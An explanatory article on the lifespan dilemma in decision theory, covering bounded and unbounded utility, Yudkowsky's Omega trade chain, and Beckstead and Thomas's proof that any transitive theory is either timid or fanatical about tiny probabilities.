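# The lifespan dilemma and bounded utility: can an agent with a utility ceiling avoid fanaticism?

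## Utility, bounds and tiny probabilities

The lifespan dilemma is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when outcomes are uncertain. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality, published it in 2009, building on an argument by the computer engineer Wei Dai. A person receives a long series of offers, each of which slightly lowers their chance of survival in exchange for a vastly longer life if they survive. Each offer is attractive on its own, but someone who accepts them all is almost certain to die at once. According to *Lifespan Dilemma*, a reference entry on the rationality forum LessWrong, a person who wants to refuse seems to have two options: give up the standard rule of maximizing expected utility, or keep the rule and place an upper limit on utility. Whether the limit is a good solution depends on what utility measures, and decision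 theorists use the word in a narrower sense than people do in everyday speech.

### Prospects and expected utility

A prospect, which many authors call a "lottery" or "gamble", is a set of possible outcomes with their probabilities. A ticket that gives forty more years of life with probability 0.7, and immediate death otherwise, is a prospect, and so is a guaranteed outcome. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and the expected utility of a prospect is the average of those numbers, weighted by probability. An agent who maximizes expected utility prefers the prospect with the higher average.

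Suppose a person gives death a utility of 0, ten more years a utility of 6 and forty more years a utility of 10. Ten years for certain has an expected utility of 6. A ticket with a 0.7 chance of forty years and a 0.3 chance of death has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, so the person takes the ticket. If the chance of survival were 0.5, the ticket would have an expected utility of 5, and the person would keep the ten years.

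Utilities are derived from the agent's preferences. The method goes back to Frank Ramsey in 1926, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates it with three holidays. A traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. To measure the gaps between them, one offers the traveller a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam and adjusts the odds until the traveller is indifferent between the lottery and a sure trip to Bangkok. If this happens at a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, then Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up the scale. With Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok gets 3/4; with Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, it gets 4. Both sets of numbers describe the same preferences, because the zero point and the size of the unit are conventions, as they are in Celsius and Fahrenheit. The agent's preferences do determine the relative size of the gaps,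 which is the same on both scales.

### What the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem leaves open

Why should an agent's preferences fit this pattern at all? In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that they must, provided that they meet four conditions:

- *Completeness.* Given any two prospects, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity.* If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
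- *Continuity.* If B ranks between A and C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- *Independence.* If A is better than B, then a given chance of A, with C otherwise, is better than the same chance of B, with C otherwise.

*Capital Games and Growth Equilibria* (2025) states that for any such preferences, there is a utility function for which one prospect is preferable to another if and only if it has the higher expected utility. Li verified a proof of this theorem by computer in *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025). Li describes independence as often the most controversial condition, since people violate it in some experiments. Many philosophers also doubt that rationality requires an agent to be able to compare any two options.

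The theorem covers prospects that each have finitely many possible outcomes, but the set of outcomes they draw from can be infinite, such as one more year of life, two more years, and so on. *A Note on the Continuity of Expected Utility Functions* (2023) points out that the result needs no special structure on that set. In Li's version the set is finite, so the utilities trivially have a maximum. When the set is infinite, the four conditions allow utility to be either bounded or unbounded, and a bound follows only from a further assumption. *VNM agents and lotteries involving an infinite number of possible outcomes*, a LessWrong post, identifies this assumption as the requirement that the agent also maximize expected utility over prospects with infinitely many outcomes, such as the St Petersburg gamble, a coin-tossing game with an infinite expected payoff.

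Multiplying every utility by a positive constant and adding another constant turns a finite limit into another finite limit, so a change of scale cannot create or remove one. Whether an agent's utility has a limit therefore depends on the agent's preferences, not the choice of scale.

### Bounded and unbounded utility

A utility function is bounded above if there is a finite number that no outcome's utility exceeds, and bounded below if there is a finite number that no outcome's utility falls below. The ceiling is the smallest number that no outcome's utility exceeds. A function is unbounded above if, for every number, some outcome has a greater utility.

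A utility function can grow more and more slowly and still have no upper bound. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* credits Daniel Bernoulli, in 1738, with distinguishing the utility of a sum of money from its amount. *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis* (2025) works through his proposal that utility grows as the logarithm of the payoff, so that each extra coin adds less utility than the one before. The logarithm still passes every finite number eventually. The function x/(x + k), where k is a positive constant, also rises with every increase in x, but it never reaches 1. Its value is one half when x equals k. The table applies both functions to further years of life, with k set at 100 and with 1 added inside the logarithm so that immediate death has utility 0.

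| Further years (x) | ln(1 + x) | x/(x + 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.909 |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 0.990 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 0.9999 |
| 10¹⁰⁰ | 230.3 | about 10⁻⁹⁸ short of 1 |

In the middle column, each tenfold increase in an already long lifespan adds about 2.3 to utility, so utility grows without limit. A utility of 1,000 takes roughly 10⁴³⁴ years, which is still finite. In the right-hand column, the first hundred years cover half the distance to the ceiling, and all the years beyond the first ten thousand together add the last hundredth.

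An agent with the right-hand function still wants to live longer. It would choose a million and one years for certain over a million for certain, and the same is true at every length. The ceiling limits only the risk that the agent will take for extra years. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, makes the general point that one can hold that every outcome could be improved on without holding that utility is unbounded. Some bounded functions do reach their ceiling and go flat, such as one that rises with each year up to a thousand and then stays constant. An agent with a flat function would be indifferent between a thousand years and a million, even when both are certain. Tarsney finds that sort of view implausible, and a defender of bounded utility doesn't need to hold it.

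### Value and utility

A ceiling on utility might reflect a limit to how good things can get. Perhaps the value of a single life is limited, so that after enough happy centuries, another adds almost nothing. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, cite Bernard Williams (1973) for the classic statement of this view. They are sceptical of it, and more sceptical of the corresponding claim about suffering, since further years of a bad life do not seem to get any less bad. A limit on value also fits poorly with utilitarianism, on which giving a benefit to a million people improves the world a million times as much as giving it to one.

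But the ceiling can instead express an attitude to risk. Someone might think that two million happy lives are exactly twice as good as one million, and still prefer one million for certain to a 51% chance of two million and nothing otherwise. This person's utility is a curved function of value. As Wilkinson (2020) explains in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, such a function may be bounded even though value is not, in which case ever larger additions of value contribute ever smaller additions of utility. This is a strong form of risk aversion. Ordinary risk aversion, such as preferring to save ten lives for certain over an even chance of saving nine or eleven, requires only that the curve flatten as it rises, which a logarithmic curve does without having a ceiling.

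Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, separates the same two thoughts, one about how good things are and one about how to weigh risks, but warns that they are not always distinct. Separating them requires a measure, independent of choices between gambles, of how much better one outcome is than another. Some philosophers doubt that such a measure exists. Quiggin (2002), in *Expected utility*, reports that von Neumann and Morgenstern denied that the spacing of their utilities had any normative significance.

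Lara Buchak's rival theory of risk gives another reason to doubt that a ceiling is a form of caution. In her theory, a separate function, r, represents the agent's attitude to risk by transforming probabilities. A chance p of an outcome y (with a utility of 0 otherwise) scores r(p) × u(y) instead of p × u(y). A cautious agent might use r(p) = p², which treats a one-in-ten chance as if it were one in a hundred. Beckstead and Thomas observe that if u is unbounded, a large enough prize can still compensate for any positive r(p), however small. On Buchak's account, a ceiling on u is most naturally a claim about the outcomes themselves.

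A bounded agent's choices follow the same arithmetic on either interpretation, but the agent's defender has to argue for different claims. On one, the ten-thousandth happy century is worth almost nothing; on the other, it may be worth as much as the first and still not justify a small risk. Much utilitarian writing uses "utility" in a third sense, to mean welfare, and *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) notes that decision theorists, economists and moral philosophers each have several senses of the word.

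### Fanaticism

Suppose that utility is the number of lives saved. *Tiny probabilities of great value*, an essay on utilitarianism.net, compares a charity that saves one person for certain with a charity that has a 1% chance of saving 1,000. The second saves ten lives in expectation, so an agent who maximizes expected lives saved must prefer it. A 0.1% chance of saving 10,000 people also saves ten in expectation, and so does a 10⁻²⁶ chance of saving 10²⁷. The agent must therefore prefer even this last gamble to saving one person for certain.

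Fanaticism is the general claim behind such verdicts. In Russell's formulation, for any finite good x and any probability p greater than zero, there is some finite good y such that getting y with probability p is better than getting x for sure. The choice of y may depend on x and p, so a better sure thing or a smaller probability may require a bigger prize. Beckstead and Thomas call nearly the same property recklessness. Negative fanaticism is the corresponding claim about losses: for any finite loss x and any positive probability p, there is some finite loss y so bad that suffering x for sure is better than facing y with probability p.

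An agent who maximizes expected utility is fanatical if and only if its utility is unbounded above. Suppose getting nothing has utility 0, and let x be any outcome with positive utility.

1. A chance p of y has expected utility p × u(y), so it beats x for sure exactly when u(y) is greater than u(x)/p.
2. If u is unbounded above, some y passes that mark whatever x and p may be, and the agent is fanatical.
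3. If u has a ceiling M, choose p = u(x)/M; then p × u(y) is never more than u(x), no y is good enough, and the agent is not fanatical.

The utility functions in the table lead to different choices between 100 further years for certain and a one-in-a-thousand chance of a longer life, with death otherwise. An agent who values years in proportion to their number takes the gamble once the prize exceeds 100,000 years. The logarithmic agent takes it only when the prize exceeds about 10²⁰⁰⁴ years. For the agent with utility x/(x + 100), the certain 100 years have a utility of 0.5 and every prize has a utility below 1, so no prize is long enough to justify giving up those years for a chance of one half or less. Diminishing returns increase the prize needed to make a fanatical choice worthwhile, but only a ceiling on utility rules that choice out.

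The wish to rule out fanaticism is an old motive for bounding utility. In *The St. Petersburg paradox*, Aumann (1977) considered a man named Paul who has unbounded utility and expects a long, happy and useful life. Paul would have to give up that life for a one in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of some sufficiently great prize, with death otherwise. Aumann found this "about as hard to swallow as the idea of infinite utility" (quoted by Tarsney). Wilkinson lists the economist Kenneth Arrow among those who had already argued for an upper bound on utility.

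Aumann's remark appeals to intuition, so its force depends on how reliable intuition about such numbers is. Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, are inclined to trust it little. They cite an experiment in which one group would pay no more to save 20,000 birds than another would pay to save 2,000. Wilkinson adds a finding that jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as with a rate of 1 in 1,000,000. People who are insensitive to such differences are poor judges of a probability of one in 10¹⁰⁰.

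*Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* replies instead that Aumann's case counts against unbounded utilities but not against infinite ones. An agent could give the long and happy life infinite utility and rank nothing above it, and would then have no reason to risk it on a long shot. However, this violates the continuity condition and creates another problem, because any chance of such a life, however slight, would outweigh every good of finite utility.

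The evidence about birds and jurors weakens Aumann's argument but doesn't refute it. It also counts against the opposite intuition, that multiplying the length of a life by an enormous number must be worth a tiny extra risk of death, because nobody can picture that many years either.

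## The lifespan dilemma step by step

Aumann's Paul had to choose once between a good life and a gamble he would almost certainly lose. In *The Lifespan Dilemma*, Yudkowsky (2009) leads a person to a similar gamble through a series of small trades, each of which looks favorable.

### The first offer

The person starts with an 80% chance of living for 10^(10^10) years and a 20% chance of dying within the hour. That number of years is a 1 followed by ten billion zeros. A salesman then makes an offer on behalf of Omega, a being of practically unlimited power who appears in many LessWrong thought experiments. For one penny, Omega will exponentiate the lifespan to 10^(10^(10^10)) years if the person survives, but will multiply the chance of survival by 0.999999, which lowers it from 80% to 79.99992%.

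The extra risk of death is eight in ten million. People who cross a road to buy a newspaper accept a small risk of death for much less. An agent who values years in proportion to their number will take the trade, and so will one whose utility is the logarithm of the lifespan. Before the trade, the logarithm (to base 10) of the long life the agent might get is ten billion, so the expected utility is about eight billion. After the trade, it is a number with ten billion digits. The possibility of an early death adds almost nothing to either figure.

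Yudkowsky also argues that so much extra time would allow new kinds of experience. Suppose a person has enough computing power to run a mind a quadrillion bits in size. With 2^(10^15) times as much, they could run every possible mind of that size. Exponentiating a life therefore opens up a vast range of possibilities, of which the old life was only one. The argument applies again at the next exponentiation, with larger minds, but only if larger minds continue to offer something worth having. Someone who doubts that has a reason to think the value of a life is limited.

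### 2.3 billion trades

After the first trade, the salesman offers to exponentiate the lifespan again on the same terms, this time for free, and then again. Ordinary notation soon becomes useless for the results. *The Lifespan Dilemma* writes 10^^n for a tower of n tens, each the exponent of the one below:

- 10^^1 = 10
- 10^^2 = 10^10, or ten billion
- 10^^3 = 10^(10^10), the lifespan at the start
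- 10^^4 = 10^(10^(10^10)), the lifespan after the first trade

Mathematicians call this operation tetration. It is repeated exponentiation, just as exponentiation is repeated multiplication. Each trade adds one ten to the tower and removes a millionth of the remaining chance of survival, so after n trades the person has a 0.8 × 0.999999ⁿ chance of living 10^^(n + 3) years.

| Trades accepted | Chance of survival |
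|---|---|
| 0 | 80% |
| 1 | 79.99992% |
| about 12,600 | 79% |
| about 64,500 | 75% |
| about 693,000 | 40% |
| about 4.4 million | 1% |
| about 2.3 billion | 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ |

The last row comes from setting 0.8 × 0.999999ⁿ equal to 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and taking natural logarithms:

n = (1000 × ln 10 + ln 0.8) / (−ln 0.999999) ≈ 2,302,360,798.

With the three tens at the start, this makes a tower about 2,302,360,800 tens high, the figure in Yudkowsky's post. The person has traded a good chance of an immense life for a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of a far longer one, and will almost certainly be dead within the hour.

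No later trade is riskier than the first. Each trade reduces the remaining chance of survival by a millionth of its current value, so the absolute reduction shrinks from eight in ten million at the start to four in ten million when the chance has fallen to 40%. The gain in years keeps growing. If the first trade was good because the risk was tiny and the reward vast, the same reason supports every later trade.

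The salesman now offers to restore the original prospect, an 80% chance of 10^(10^10) years, for another penny. Most people would pay, leaving them with what they had at the start, less two cents. Decision theorists call this a money pump, a series of trades that the agent finds acceptable one by one but that together produce a sure loss. The loss here is trivial, but it shows that the person's preferences violate transitivity, because they preferred each prospect to the one before it and yet prefer the first to the last.

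### The second round

A person who has just lost two cents this way might decide to refuse further offers, so Yudkowsky makes the next one more tempting. Omega first raises the lifespan from 10^(10^10) years to 10^^10 years for free, leaving the chance of survival at 80%. It then asks for a penny to tetrate the lifespan, making it 10^^(10^^10) years. Written as a tower of exponents, this number would be 10^^10 tens high. Even 10^^2 is ten billion, which is more than the number of tens in the first round's tower. This time Omega multiplies the chance of survival by 0.9999999999, so it falls from 80% to 79.999999992%.

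This single trade gives a far longer life than the entire first chain did, while reducing the chance of survival by only a minute fraction as much. Anyone who thought even some of the earlier trades worthwhile seems to have a stronger reason to take this one. But Omega admits that more offers will follow, each tetrating the lifespan again, and that the chain will lead to a survival probability of 1/(10^^^20). The third arrow stands for repeated tetration, just as the second stands for repeated exponentiation. Omega can then continue with even faster-growing functions and even smaller probabilities.

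When the person protests, the salesman replies that to avoid the end of the path "you've got to refuse some particular step along the way". By transitivity, if every step were an improvement, the last prospect would be better than the first. Someone who denies that it is better must therefore hold that at least one step wasn't an improvement, even though it offered a vastly longer life for almost no risk.

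Yudkowsky asked readers for their reactions, which varied. Some would accept the whole chain. One would stop at about 79%, because the difference between a one-in-five and a one-in-four chance of dying soon seemed huge. Another asked what could be special about 78.5% rather than a number a trillionth lower, and a third answered that all preferences are arbitrary somewhere. That last reply has some force, since people do draw lines whose exact position they can't justify. Still, a person who stops at 79% has already accepted about 12,600 trades and must turn down the next, which carries a slightly smaller absolute risk and a larger prize than the one before it.

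### Replies that change the case

Many of the commenters looked for a way out in the details of the story.

In reality, a promise of 10^^4 years of life would almost certainly be false, which is reason enough for most people to turn it down. But thought experiments about Omega conventionally treat its word as completely reliable. This is unrealistic, but it separates the choice between the prospects from the question of how much to believe a stranger.

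*Boredom.* A person might dread so long a life, or doubt that it could hold enough variety. Yudkowsky supposes that fun never runs out, citing his essays on "fun theory", and stipulates that the person will never lack memory or other resources. One commenter argued that a finite amount of matter has only finitely many arrangements, which limits the theorems one can discover and the pleasures one can have, but later conceded that such physical limits do not bind Omega. Outside the thought experiment, however, good experiences may run out. If they do, the value of a life has a limit, and a ceiling on utility describes the facts.

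On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible result of a quantum event occurs in some branch of reality. Several commenters inferred that some version of the person is sure to survive each trade, so the person loses nothing by accepting the whole chain. They added that the survivor could even use the new computing power to simulate the versions who died. The scenario can exclude this by stipulating that the outcome is the same in every branch, so that either all versions of the person die or none do. As one commenter observed, not all probabilities are quantum probabilities. The reply may fail even for those that are. A person who cares about branches in proportion to their weight faces the original choice again, because by the end of the chain they are dead in branches that hold nearly all the weight.

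The salesman says at the outset that real immortality is not available, and the lifespans on offer are totals that nothing the person does later can extend. This rules out one reason for refusing to risk 10^(10^10) years for a longer finite life, which is the hope of using those years to discover how to live for ever.

Another suggestion was to make death infinitely bad, so that no reward could justify any increase in the risk. But the person dies eventually in every outcome, so they would suffer the infinite loss whatever they chose. If only death within the hour counts as infinitely bad, then nobody should ever cross a road for an ordinary reward. Another commenter reached a similar verdict by maximizing the expected logarithm of lifespan, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. But the unlucky person lives for up to an hour, and the logarithm of an hour, measured in years, is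 about −4. The loss is therefore finite, and an agent with this utility function accepts the trades.

### Wei Dai's argument

Wei Dai proposed the original argument to show that unbounded utility leads to an absurd result (a reductio ad absurdum), and Yudkowsky added the chain. Dai's version reaches fanaticism about lifespan in one step. If an agent's utility rises without limit as lifespan grows, the agent must be willing to give up an 80% chance of some large number of years for a 1/(3^^^3) chance of some sufficiently longer life. The number 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents made of 7,625,597,484,987 threes.

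Taken alone, Dai's argument seems to favour a utility ceiling, because a person with one can refuse the leap, and refusing looks sensible. Yudkowsky noticed that one can break the leap into steps that each look irresistible, so denying Dai's conclusion means reversing a preference somewhere in the chain. He wrote that the problem "actually confuses me", although he thought the answers to two related puzzles were obvious.

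One of those puzzles was Derek Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, which Yudkowsky calls the dilemma's little brother. In Parfit's argument, which doesn't involve probabilities, a series of apparent improvements leads from a small, very happy population to a huge one whose lives are barely worth living. The dilemma also resembles Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger promises an enormous benefit in return for a small payment. However, LessWrong notes that nobody specifies the probability in the mugging, whereas Omega states the exact odds. Unlike the St Petersburg gamble, the dilemma needs only finitely many steps.

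### Two opposed arguments

Dai's leap yields an argument against unbounded utility:

1. An agent who maximizes expected utility, and whose utility has no upper bound as lifespan grows, would exchange an 80% chance of 10^(10^10) years for a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of some longer finite life.
2. No reasonable agent would make that exchange.
3. Therefore, no reasonable agent maximizes expected utility with an unbounded utility function for lifespan.

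The steps of Yudkowsky's chain yield an argument against bounded utility:

1. An agent who maximizes expected utility, and whose utility for lifespan has a ceiling, will at some point refuse to give up a millionth of its chance of survival, however long the life on offer.
2. It is never reasonable to refuse such a trade if the life on offer is long enough.
3. Therefore, no reasonable agent maximizes expected utility with a bounded utility function for lifespan.

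The first premise of each argument follows from arithmetic, so the disagreement is about the second premises. In the second argument, the first premise holds because some finite life has a utility within a millionth of the ceiling, and a longer life can't add enough utility to outweigh the risk.

Since a utility function either has a ceiling or lacks one, a person who accepts both second premises cannot maximize expected utility. Giving up expected utility does not remove the conflict. If a long enough life always justifies the loss of a millionth of one's chance of survival, then by transitivity about 2.3 billion such trades justify the exchange that is unreasonable according to the first argument. This reasoning does not use the concept of utility, and Beckstead and Thomas have proved a general version of it.

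One commenter doubted that an argument of either kind could give a person a reason to change their utility function. The commenter wrote that if someone cares about a thing without limit, adopting a bounded function would only make them pursue something else. Dai replied that an argument from absurd decisions at least seemed coherent and might persuade people. His reply is reasonable if people learn what they value partly by considering cases. A person may be sure that a longer life is better without having considered whether the value of a longer life has a limit, and their reaction to the end of the chain is evidence about whether it does.

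A later comment in the same exchange gave a reason to revise in the other direction. Suppose Omega offers, for a penny, to replace an 80% chance of living 10^^3 years with an 80% chance of living 10^^4 years. An agent close enough to its utility ceiling would value the improvement at less than a penny and decline. The commenter found that absurd too. The example involves no small probabilities, so distrust of long shots cannot explain the refusal.

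### Slowly growing utility

A person with an unbounded utility function might still stop accepting Omega's offers in time if the function grew slowly enough. The logarithm doesn't grow slowly enough, because it undoes only one exponentiation and the lifespans in the chain are towers of exponents. A commenter under *The Lifespan Dilemma* therefore proposed using the logarithm up to some lifespan, the logarithm of the logarithm beyond it, and so on. In general, utility would be the inverse of whatever function Omega was using to build its large numbers.

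For the first chain, that inverse is the height of the tower. Let a life of 10^^h years have utility h, and let death within the hour have utility 0. Increases in lifespan that defy description now count for very little: going from 10^^3 to 10^^4 years raises utility from 3 to 4. Suppose that the agent has a chance p of living for 10^^h years. The next trade would give it a chance 0.999999 × p of living for 10^^(h + 1) years. It accepts if

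0.999999 × p × (h + 1) > p × h.

The p cancels, and the condition reduces to h < 999,999. Starting from a height of 3, the agent accepts 999,996 trades and is then indifferent to the next one. By then its chance of survival has dropped to 0.8 × 0.999999^999,996, or about 29%, so even this agent gives up well over half of its original chance before it stops.

The halt is also temporary, because Omega can change the offer. Adding two tens to the tower instead of one is enough to make the next trade attractive. If each trade makes the tower ten times as high, utility rises tenfold while the chance of survival falls by a millionth, so the agent never has a reason to stop. About 2.3 billion more trades reduce its chance of survival to 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. The agent could respond by adopting a function that grows even more slowly, but Omega could then build lifespans with a faster-growing one.

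If an agent maximizes expected utility and its utility function is unbounded, Omega can always offer another trade that the agent will accept. The trade only has to offer a life whose utility exceeds that of the present one by slightly more than a millionth, and without an upper bound such a life always exists. Only a ceiling on utility stops every such chain of trades, because utility that rises by a millionth at each step eventually passes any finite limit.

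The point holds even for functions that no computer could evaluate. One commenter suggested that the value of a lifespan might depend on the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the number of years. Such a measure can grow more slowly than the inverse of any computable function. Dai answered that Omega would then have to offer uncomputably large lifespans, which it could still describe. He mentioned the Busy Beaver function, which gives the largest number that a program of a given length can print before halting and outgrows every computable function. He added that if no such description could persuade the person to keep trading, their utility is in effect bounded.

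## Why every transitive theory is timid or fanatical

Only a utility ceiling stops every chain of trades for an agent who maximizes expected utility. Beckstead and Thomas prove a more general result that also covers agents who follow another rule or no explicit rule. Their paper appeared online in the philosophy journal *Noûs* in 2023 and grew out of a chapter of Beckstead's doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013). Thomas credits Beckstead with the main ideas.

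### The devil's deals

A dying person holds a ticket from God that is good for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999 and nothing otherwise. The next ticket gives 100 years with probability 0.999², or about 0.998, and deal n gives 10ⁿ years with probability 0.999ⁿ. The chance of survival falls to about a half after 693 trades and to a tenth after about 2,300. After 50,000 trades, the person will almost certainly die that night, with less than one chance in 10²¹ of living 10^50,000 years.

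The payoff in these offers grows tenfold each time, much more slowly than in Omega's, which exponentiate it. Even so, each trade multiplies the expected number of years by 9.99. An agent whose utility is the logarithm of the lifespan would stop trading early. The logarithm of 10ⁿ is proportional to n, so this agent accepts the next deal as long as 0.999 × (n + 1) is greater than n, which stops being true at deal 999, when the chance of survival is about 37%. But the devil could keep this agent trading by squaring the number of years each time instead of multiplying it by ten. A general result therefore has to let the payoff grow as fast as the agent's preferences require.

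### Timidity, fanaticism and non-transitivity

Beckstead and Thomas consider prospects that give a payoff x with probability p and nothing otherwise. The payoff is a finite amount of some good, measured from a fixed baseline, and there is no limit to how large it can be.

They also need to define a slight drop in probability. A standard of closeness is a rule for when two positive probabilities count as close. It must be symmetric, so that if p is close to q, then q is close to p. For each p, there must also be an interval extending both above and below p in which every number counts as close to p. One such rule counts two probabilities as close if the smaller is at least 99.9% of the larger.

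The three properties are then:

- *Timidity.* Whatever the standard of closeness, there are a finite payoff x and two close probabilities, p and a smaller q, such that x with probability p is no worse than y with probability q, for every finite payoff y.
- *Fanaticism.* As before, for any finite payoff x and positive probability p, some finite y with probability p is better than x for sure.
- *Non-transitivity.* For some prospects A, B and C, A is better than B and B than C, yet A is not better than C.

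Every theory of the value of prospects must have at least one of these properties. The phrase "whatever the standard of closeness" means that an agent who refuses to give up a thousandth of its chance of survival is not necessarily timid, because it might still give up a trillionth of that chance whenever the payoff is large enough. In that case the devil can ask for a trillionth at a time and bring the probability down to one in 10²¹ after about 48 trillion trades.

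### The proof

1. Suppose that a theory is not timid. Then, on some standard of closeness, a large enough payoff always makes up for a slight drop in probability. Given any x, and any close p and q with q smaller, some finite y with probability q is better than x with probability p.
2. Start with any payoff x for sure, and pick any positive target probability, however small. Go from certainty to the target in a finite number of slight drops.
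3. At each drop, choose a payoff large enough to make the new prospect better than the one before. The last prospect offers some finite payoff with the target probability.
4. If the theory is transitive, the last prospect is better than the first. Since the starting payoff and the target were arbitrary, the theory is fanatical.

Step 2 might seem open to doubt because successive drops in probability can shrink. For example, the sequence 1, 3/4, 5/8, 9/16 and so on approaches 1/2 but never reaches it. If slight drops could never take the probability below some threshold, a transitive theory could avoid both timidity and fanaticism.

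Ken Binmore and Alex Voorhoeve raised this worry about a similar argument concerning pain, and compared it to Zeno's paradox of Achilles and the tortoise. Carlson replies in *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox* that the objection's success depends on how one reads the claim that a slightly milder but much longer pain is worse. If the size of a "slight" difference may vary from one pain to the next, the steps can shrink so that the sequence never gets from agony to mild discomfort. If a single fixed difference works for every pain, equal steps get there in a finite number of moves.

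A chain of slight drops in probability can get past any positive threshold t, because the definition of closeness counts every number in some interval around t as close to t. Once the chain enters that interval from above, one slight drop can take it to t and another can take it below. On the 99.9% rule, for example, the probability can drop from 0.5004 to 0.5 and then to 0.4996.

A transitive theory also can't be both timid and fanatical if it ranks a sure payoff at least as high as a chance of the same payoff. If the theory is fanatical, then for any x, p and q there is some y such that y with probability q is better than x for sure. By transitivity, y with probability q is then also better than x with probability p, so the theory isn't timid. Such a theory therefore avoids fanaticism if and only if it is timid.

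### What the proof leaves open

The proof does not use utility or averages, and it does not assume independence, continuity, or that the agent can compare every pair of prospects. An agent who cannot compare two neighbouring deals, however large the second payoff, counts as timid, because timidity only requires that the safer prospect be "no worse".

The same argument can be made with lives saved instead of years lived. Francis's *Summary* of the argument, written for the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford, describes a version in which each ticket saves ten times as many people as the last. Francis allows that a person might reasonably doubt whether a tenfold longer life is always worth a slightly greater risk of dying now. That doubt is harder to sustain when the payoff is other people's lives, because a long life might become repetitive, whereas the ten-thousandth person rescued has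 as much to lose as the first.

The result applies to one kind of good at a time, so a theory could be timid about extra years for one person and fanatical about the number of people saved. The result also assumes that payoffs have no maximum. If the number of possible lives were limited, the devil would eventually have nothing better to offer.

### Expected utility and risk-weighted utility

An agent who maximizes expected utility is fanatical if its utility has no ceiling, and timid if it has one. Under the 99.9% rule, once the agent has a chance of a payoff whose utility is at least 99.9% of the ceiling, it refuses to trade that chance for one 99.9% as likely, however large the new payoff. If the trade reduces the probability by less, the agent still refuses once its payoff is close enough to the ceiling.

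Many moral theories are fanatical when combined with expected value maximization. Beckstead and Thomas point out that this is true of theories other than utilitarianism too. Giving priority to the badly off, or counting equality as a further good, does not in itself limit how valuable an outcome can be.

Under Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory, caution alone is not enough for an agent without a utility ceiling to avoid fanaticism. The theory gives each agent a risk function r, which transforms probabilities and increases from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. The weight of an outcome is r of the chance of getting something at least that good, minus r of the chance of getting something strictly better. These weights are ordinary probabilities if r(p) = p, but bad outcomes get more weight if r(p) = p². In an even gamble between utilities of 0 and 10, for example, r(p) = p² gives the better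 outcome a weight of 1/4, so the gamble is worth 2.5 instead of 5.

The risk-weighted expected utility of a chance p of y, with a utility of 0 otherwise, is r(p) × u(y). Suppose a cautious agent with r(p) = p² values years in proportion to their number. Each of the devil's deals multiplies the weight of survival by 0.999², or about 0.998, and the payoff by ten. The ticket's value still rises by a factor of about 9.98, so the agent takes all 50,000 deals. Other risk functions only change how large the payoffs must be. Since r always increases with p, a ceiling on u makes the agent timid, as in expected utility theory.

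An agent without a utility ceiling could avoid fanaticism only if its risk function fell to zero, or infinitely close to it, while the probability p was still positive. The agent would then be discounting small probabilities, which is another form of timidity.

### The same choice about suffering

The devil could also offer deals that involve suffering. Suppose that a person faces a certain year of misery, and that each deal makes the misery ten times as long but a thousandth less likely. Each deal seems worse than the one before. If so, transitivity implies that the person should prefer the certain year to the result of 50,000 deals, which is a chance of less than one in 10²¹ of 10^50,000 years of misery. A theory that accepts this is negatively fanatical. To avoid negative fanaticism, a transitive theory must be negatively timid. It must hold that, at some point, a slight reduction in the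 probability of suffering is worth accepting no matter how much longer the suffering would last.

Under expected utility theory, negative timidity requires a lower bound on utility. Beckstead and Thomas consider the positive and negative versions of the paradox about equally counterintuitive, but think the case against timidity is, if anything, stronger for bad outcomes. One reason is that a lower bound makes an agent gamble recklessly to escape losses, whereas an upper bound makes it very cautious about gains. Suppose that x years of misery have a utility of −x/(x + 100), which never falls below −1. A hundred years of misery for certain has a utility of −0.5. A coin toss between no misery and a million years of it has an expected utility of about −0.49995, so the agent prefers the coin toss. It would still do so if the million were replaced by any larger number.

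The two bounds are independent, so an agent's utility could have a ceiling but no floor. Such an agent would be timid about happiness and fanatical about suffering.

### Denying transitivity

Someone who thinks that each of the devil's original deals is better than the one before, but that the first is better than the last, can keep all these judgements by denying that "better than" is transitive. The main case for doing so does not come from gambles. Temkin (2014), in *Rethinking the Good*, builds it on an example about pain, developing an idea of the philosopher Stuart Rachels. (Temkin also supervised Beckstead's thesis.)

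Temkin has asked thousands of people two questions. The first is whether it would be better to suffer a certain pain, or one that is slightly less intense but lasts two, three or five times as long. The second is whether it would be better to add two years of excruciating torture to a very long life with fifteen mosquito bites a month, or to add one more bite every month. Temkin estimates that well over 95% of people in these informal polls choose the shorter pain and the extra bite. Together these answers conflict with transitivity, because a series of small reductions in intensity, each with a large increase in duration, leads from the torture to the extra bites. If each step makes things worse, transitivity implies that the extra bites are worse than the torture.

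Temkin suggests that transitivity may fail because some values are essentially comparative. On the usual view, each outcome has a degree of goodness that depends only on its own features, so "better than" is transitive, just as "greater than" is for numbers. On an essentially comparative view, the factors that matter depend on which outcomes one is comparing. Duration might decide which of two similarly intense pains is worse, while intensity might decide between torture and a mosquito bite. One could treat the devil's deals the same way, with the size of the payoff settling the choice between neighbouring deals and the near certainty of death settling the choice between the first and the last.

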